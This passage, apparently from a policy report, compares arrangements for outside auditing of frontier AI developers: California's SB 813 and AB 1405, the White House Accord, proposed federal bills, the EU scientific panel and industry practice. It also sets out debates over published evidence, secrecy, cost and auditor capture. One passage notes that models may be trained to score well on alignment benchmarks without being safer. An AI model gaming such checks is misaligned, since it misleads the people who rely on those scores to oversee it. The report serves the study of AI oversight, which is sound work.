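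The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. An auditor applies to the state's Government Operations Agency and proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. This takes some control of the metric away from the developer, but no developer has to hire such an auditor. An earlier version, described by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a state commission write a minimum standard and an advanced safety standard for these assessments, but the final law contains neither.

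The law lets a company pay its auditor at market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying for a particular verdict, but a lenient auditor can still attract more clients, as happened with pollution auditors in Gujarat. The law also gives companies a motive to look for a lenient auditor, because if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

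AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct audits needed for compliance with state law. Newsom has ordered the agency to publish the criteria for SB 813's auditors by May 2027.

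The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, relies on auditors that the companies hire. NPR quotes its promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire one by December 31. The companies' own minimum standards for safety controls are due a month later, so an auditor may start work before those standards exist. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

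Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could stop a dangerous model, and none would weaken stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would send government evaluators into the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

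The European Union already has a public body of outside experts, a scientific panel of 60 members that started work in June 2026, according to The Next Web. If the panel finds that a general-purpose model poses a concrete EU-wide risk, it can issue an alert that lets the Commission use its powers of investigation. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

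The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, leaves more to its members. It describes a process in which a company's internal teams assess dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and outsiders confirm or supplement their work "where appropriate".

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker sees | Who sets the metric | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
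| Assurance levels (proposal) | Accredited private auditors; alternatives to payment by the company still need work | More non-public information at each level | Auditor | Report to the board and sometimes regulators; possible effects on insurance and government contracts |
| Embedded assessments (company promises; fuller proposal) | Company invites the evaluator; METR takes no fee | Systems, staff and documents, as an employee would | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Proposal: report to the board, and to government if a serious problem persists |
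| SB 813 (signed) | Company chooses whether to hire an approved auditor, and may pay it | What the company agrees to show | Auditor proposes it when applying for approval | No automatic penalty; the audit can matter in court |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Company | What the company agrees to show | Company writes its own standards | Review by a board committee; no legal penalty |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI (not law) | Federal regulator oversees evaluation | Under SAFE AI, evaluators work inside companies | Regulator has a role, but FRONTIER sets no binding standards | Government could block the model |
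| EU scientific panel (in operation) | Public appointment; funding for large investigations is unsettled | Documents, through the Commission | Panel judges whether the risk justifies an alert | Commission can investigate, fine the company or restrict the model |
| Frontier Model Forum (industry practice) | Company | What the company provides | Mostly the company | Company decides |

When checks depend on a company's invitation, a bad finding carries no automatic legal penalty. A better metric would help, but the company could still decide what to do about the result. The EU panel cannot itself restrict a model, but it can alert a regulator that can.

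### Evidence before verification

Most of these arrangements assume that an auditor has a definite claim or standard to check. A financial auditor, for example, can check whether a company earned $2 billion. Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated OpenAI, objects that auditors have no such precise claim to check about loss of control, and no settled way to measure it.

Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as people intend. But outsiders struggle to tell whether a good score means the model is safer or only that it was trained to do well on the benchmark. Risk is also hard to forecast even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce far more powerful systems. The companies' public claims are vague, and no company's claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. An auditor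 who certified these claims would lend authority to statements that may mean very little.

Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about a danger, looking for evidence in many ways, and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge the interpretation of the evidence for themselves.

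Cotra expects published evidence to have three benefits. First, companies could learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so researchers study rivals' system cards and risk reports, which rarely explain a safety practice in enough detail to copy. Second, scientists outside the industry could take part in debates about safety standards. They might give more weight to safety, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain less than company employees from faster development. Third, readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

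For the OpenAI investigation, METR published a description of its methods but not the instructions it gave its AI analysts or the code it used. Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can.

Cotra treats published evidence as a step toward governance, not a permanent substitute for it. The evidence is meant to help researchers and companies develop common technical standards, which somebody would then enforce across the industry and internationally. Cotra and those who want audits now disagree mainly about which work should come first.

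Cotra's objection is strongest for claims about loss of control. Other claims are precise enough to check, such as whether a company tested a model before release or whether its monitoring covers every internal agent. METR usefully compared Anthropic's public statement about acceleration with the private figures, even though there was no agreed measure of the overall danger. Auditors could do more checks like this while scientists work on how to measure that danger.

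Publication also has limits, which Cotra partly acknowledges. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation, so publication alone cannot tell the public how far to trust a company. Investigators can publish only what the developer lets them see and release, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed. Evaluators had already published the 1,120 findings in the Belfer Center study, yet companies rarely documented a response to the serious ones. More evidence could make good standards possible, but someone would still have to impose them.

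### Secrecy, cost and capture

Developers worry that outside evaluators will leak trade secrets or dangerous information. Attackers have targeted one evaluator, METR (2026). In March, they stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but the attempts show that an evaluator holding several developers' secrets would attract thieves.

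To protect company secrets, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work on site, under supervision and apart from unrelated projects, with limits on what they may take away. Companies could also vet evaluators and require them to wait before joining a competitor. On-site evaluators may come across more secrets by accident than remote ones, but the company has more control over the setting. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

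These precautions justify withholding information from the public more easily than withholding it from a regulator. An evaluator could give a regulator the full report and publish a shorter one. Readers of the shorter report would then depend on the evaluator's judgment, so they would need some way to assess the evaluator. This is one reason Cotra wants so much evidence made public.

The objection that such investigations cost too much can now be weighed against a figure, the $400,000 in credits for six days at OpenAI. That is 0.08% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. Twelve such investigations a year would cost $4.8 million in credits, or about 1%. The leading developers earn far more than $500 million, so they could afford the computing, although the figure leaves out salaries and the time of the company's own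 staff.

Expertise is harder to obtain. Three investigators had to review about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to rely on AI analysts that made errors. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told reporters that the field was using unproven and flawed tools to make up for too little human time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person at each company, which would save time but would not produce more experts. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to grow quickly but list keeping its quality high among the most urgent problems.

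It matters who provides the computing, as well as what it costs. Between the first and last visits, OpenAI raised the amount of text METR's AI analysts could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. This helped the investigation, but it also shows that a developer can determine how thorough an inquiry is without refusing any questions. An independent fund for computing would remove some of that control, but the developer might still have to provide access to its most capable models.

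Capture is the danger that evaluators come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. The rise in some credit ratings after issuers began paying for them suggests that payment can cause it. Refusing payment helps, but evaluators may still worry about future invitations, as METR described at OpenAI. That worry did not stop METR from criticizing Anthropic's risk report. Disclosing conflicts lets readers make some allowance for them, but it does not show what an evaluator with guaranteed access would have written.

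A government inspector with a legal right of entry would not depend on a developer's invitation to return. But inspectors can also become too close to an industry, and the FAA, despite its legal powers, let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove the reward for leniency, but neither SB 813 nor the White House Accord requires these measures.
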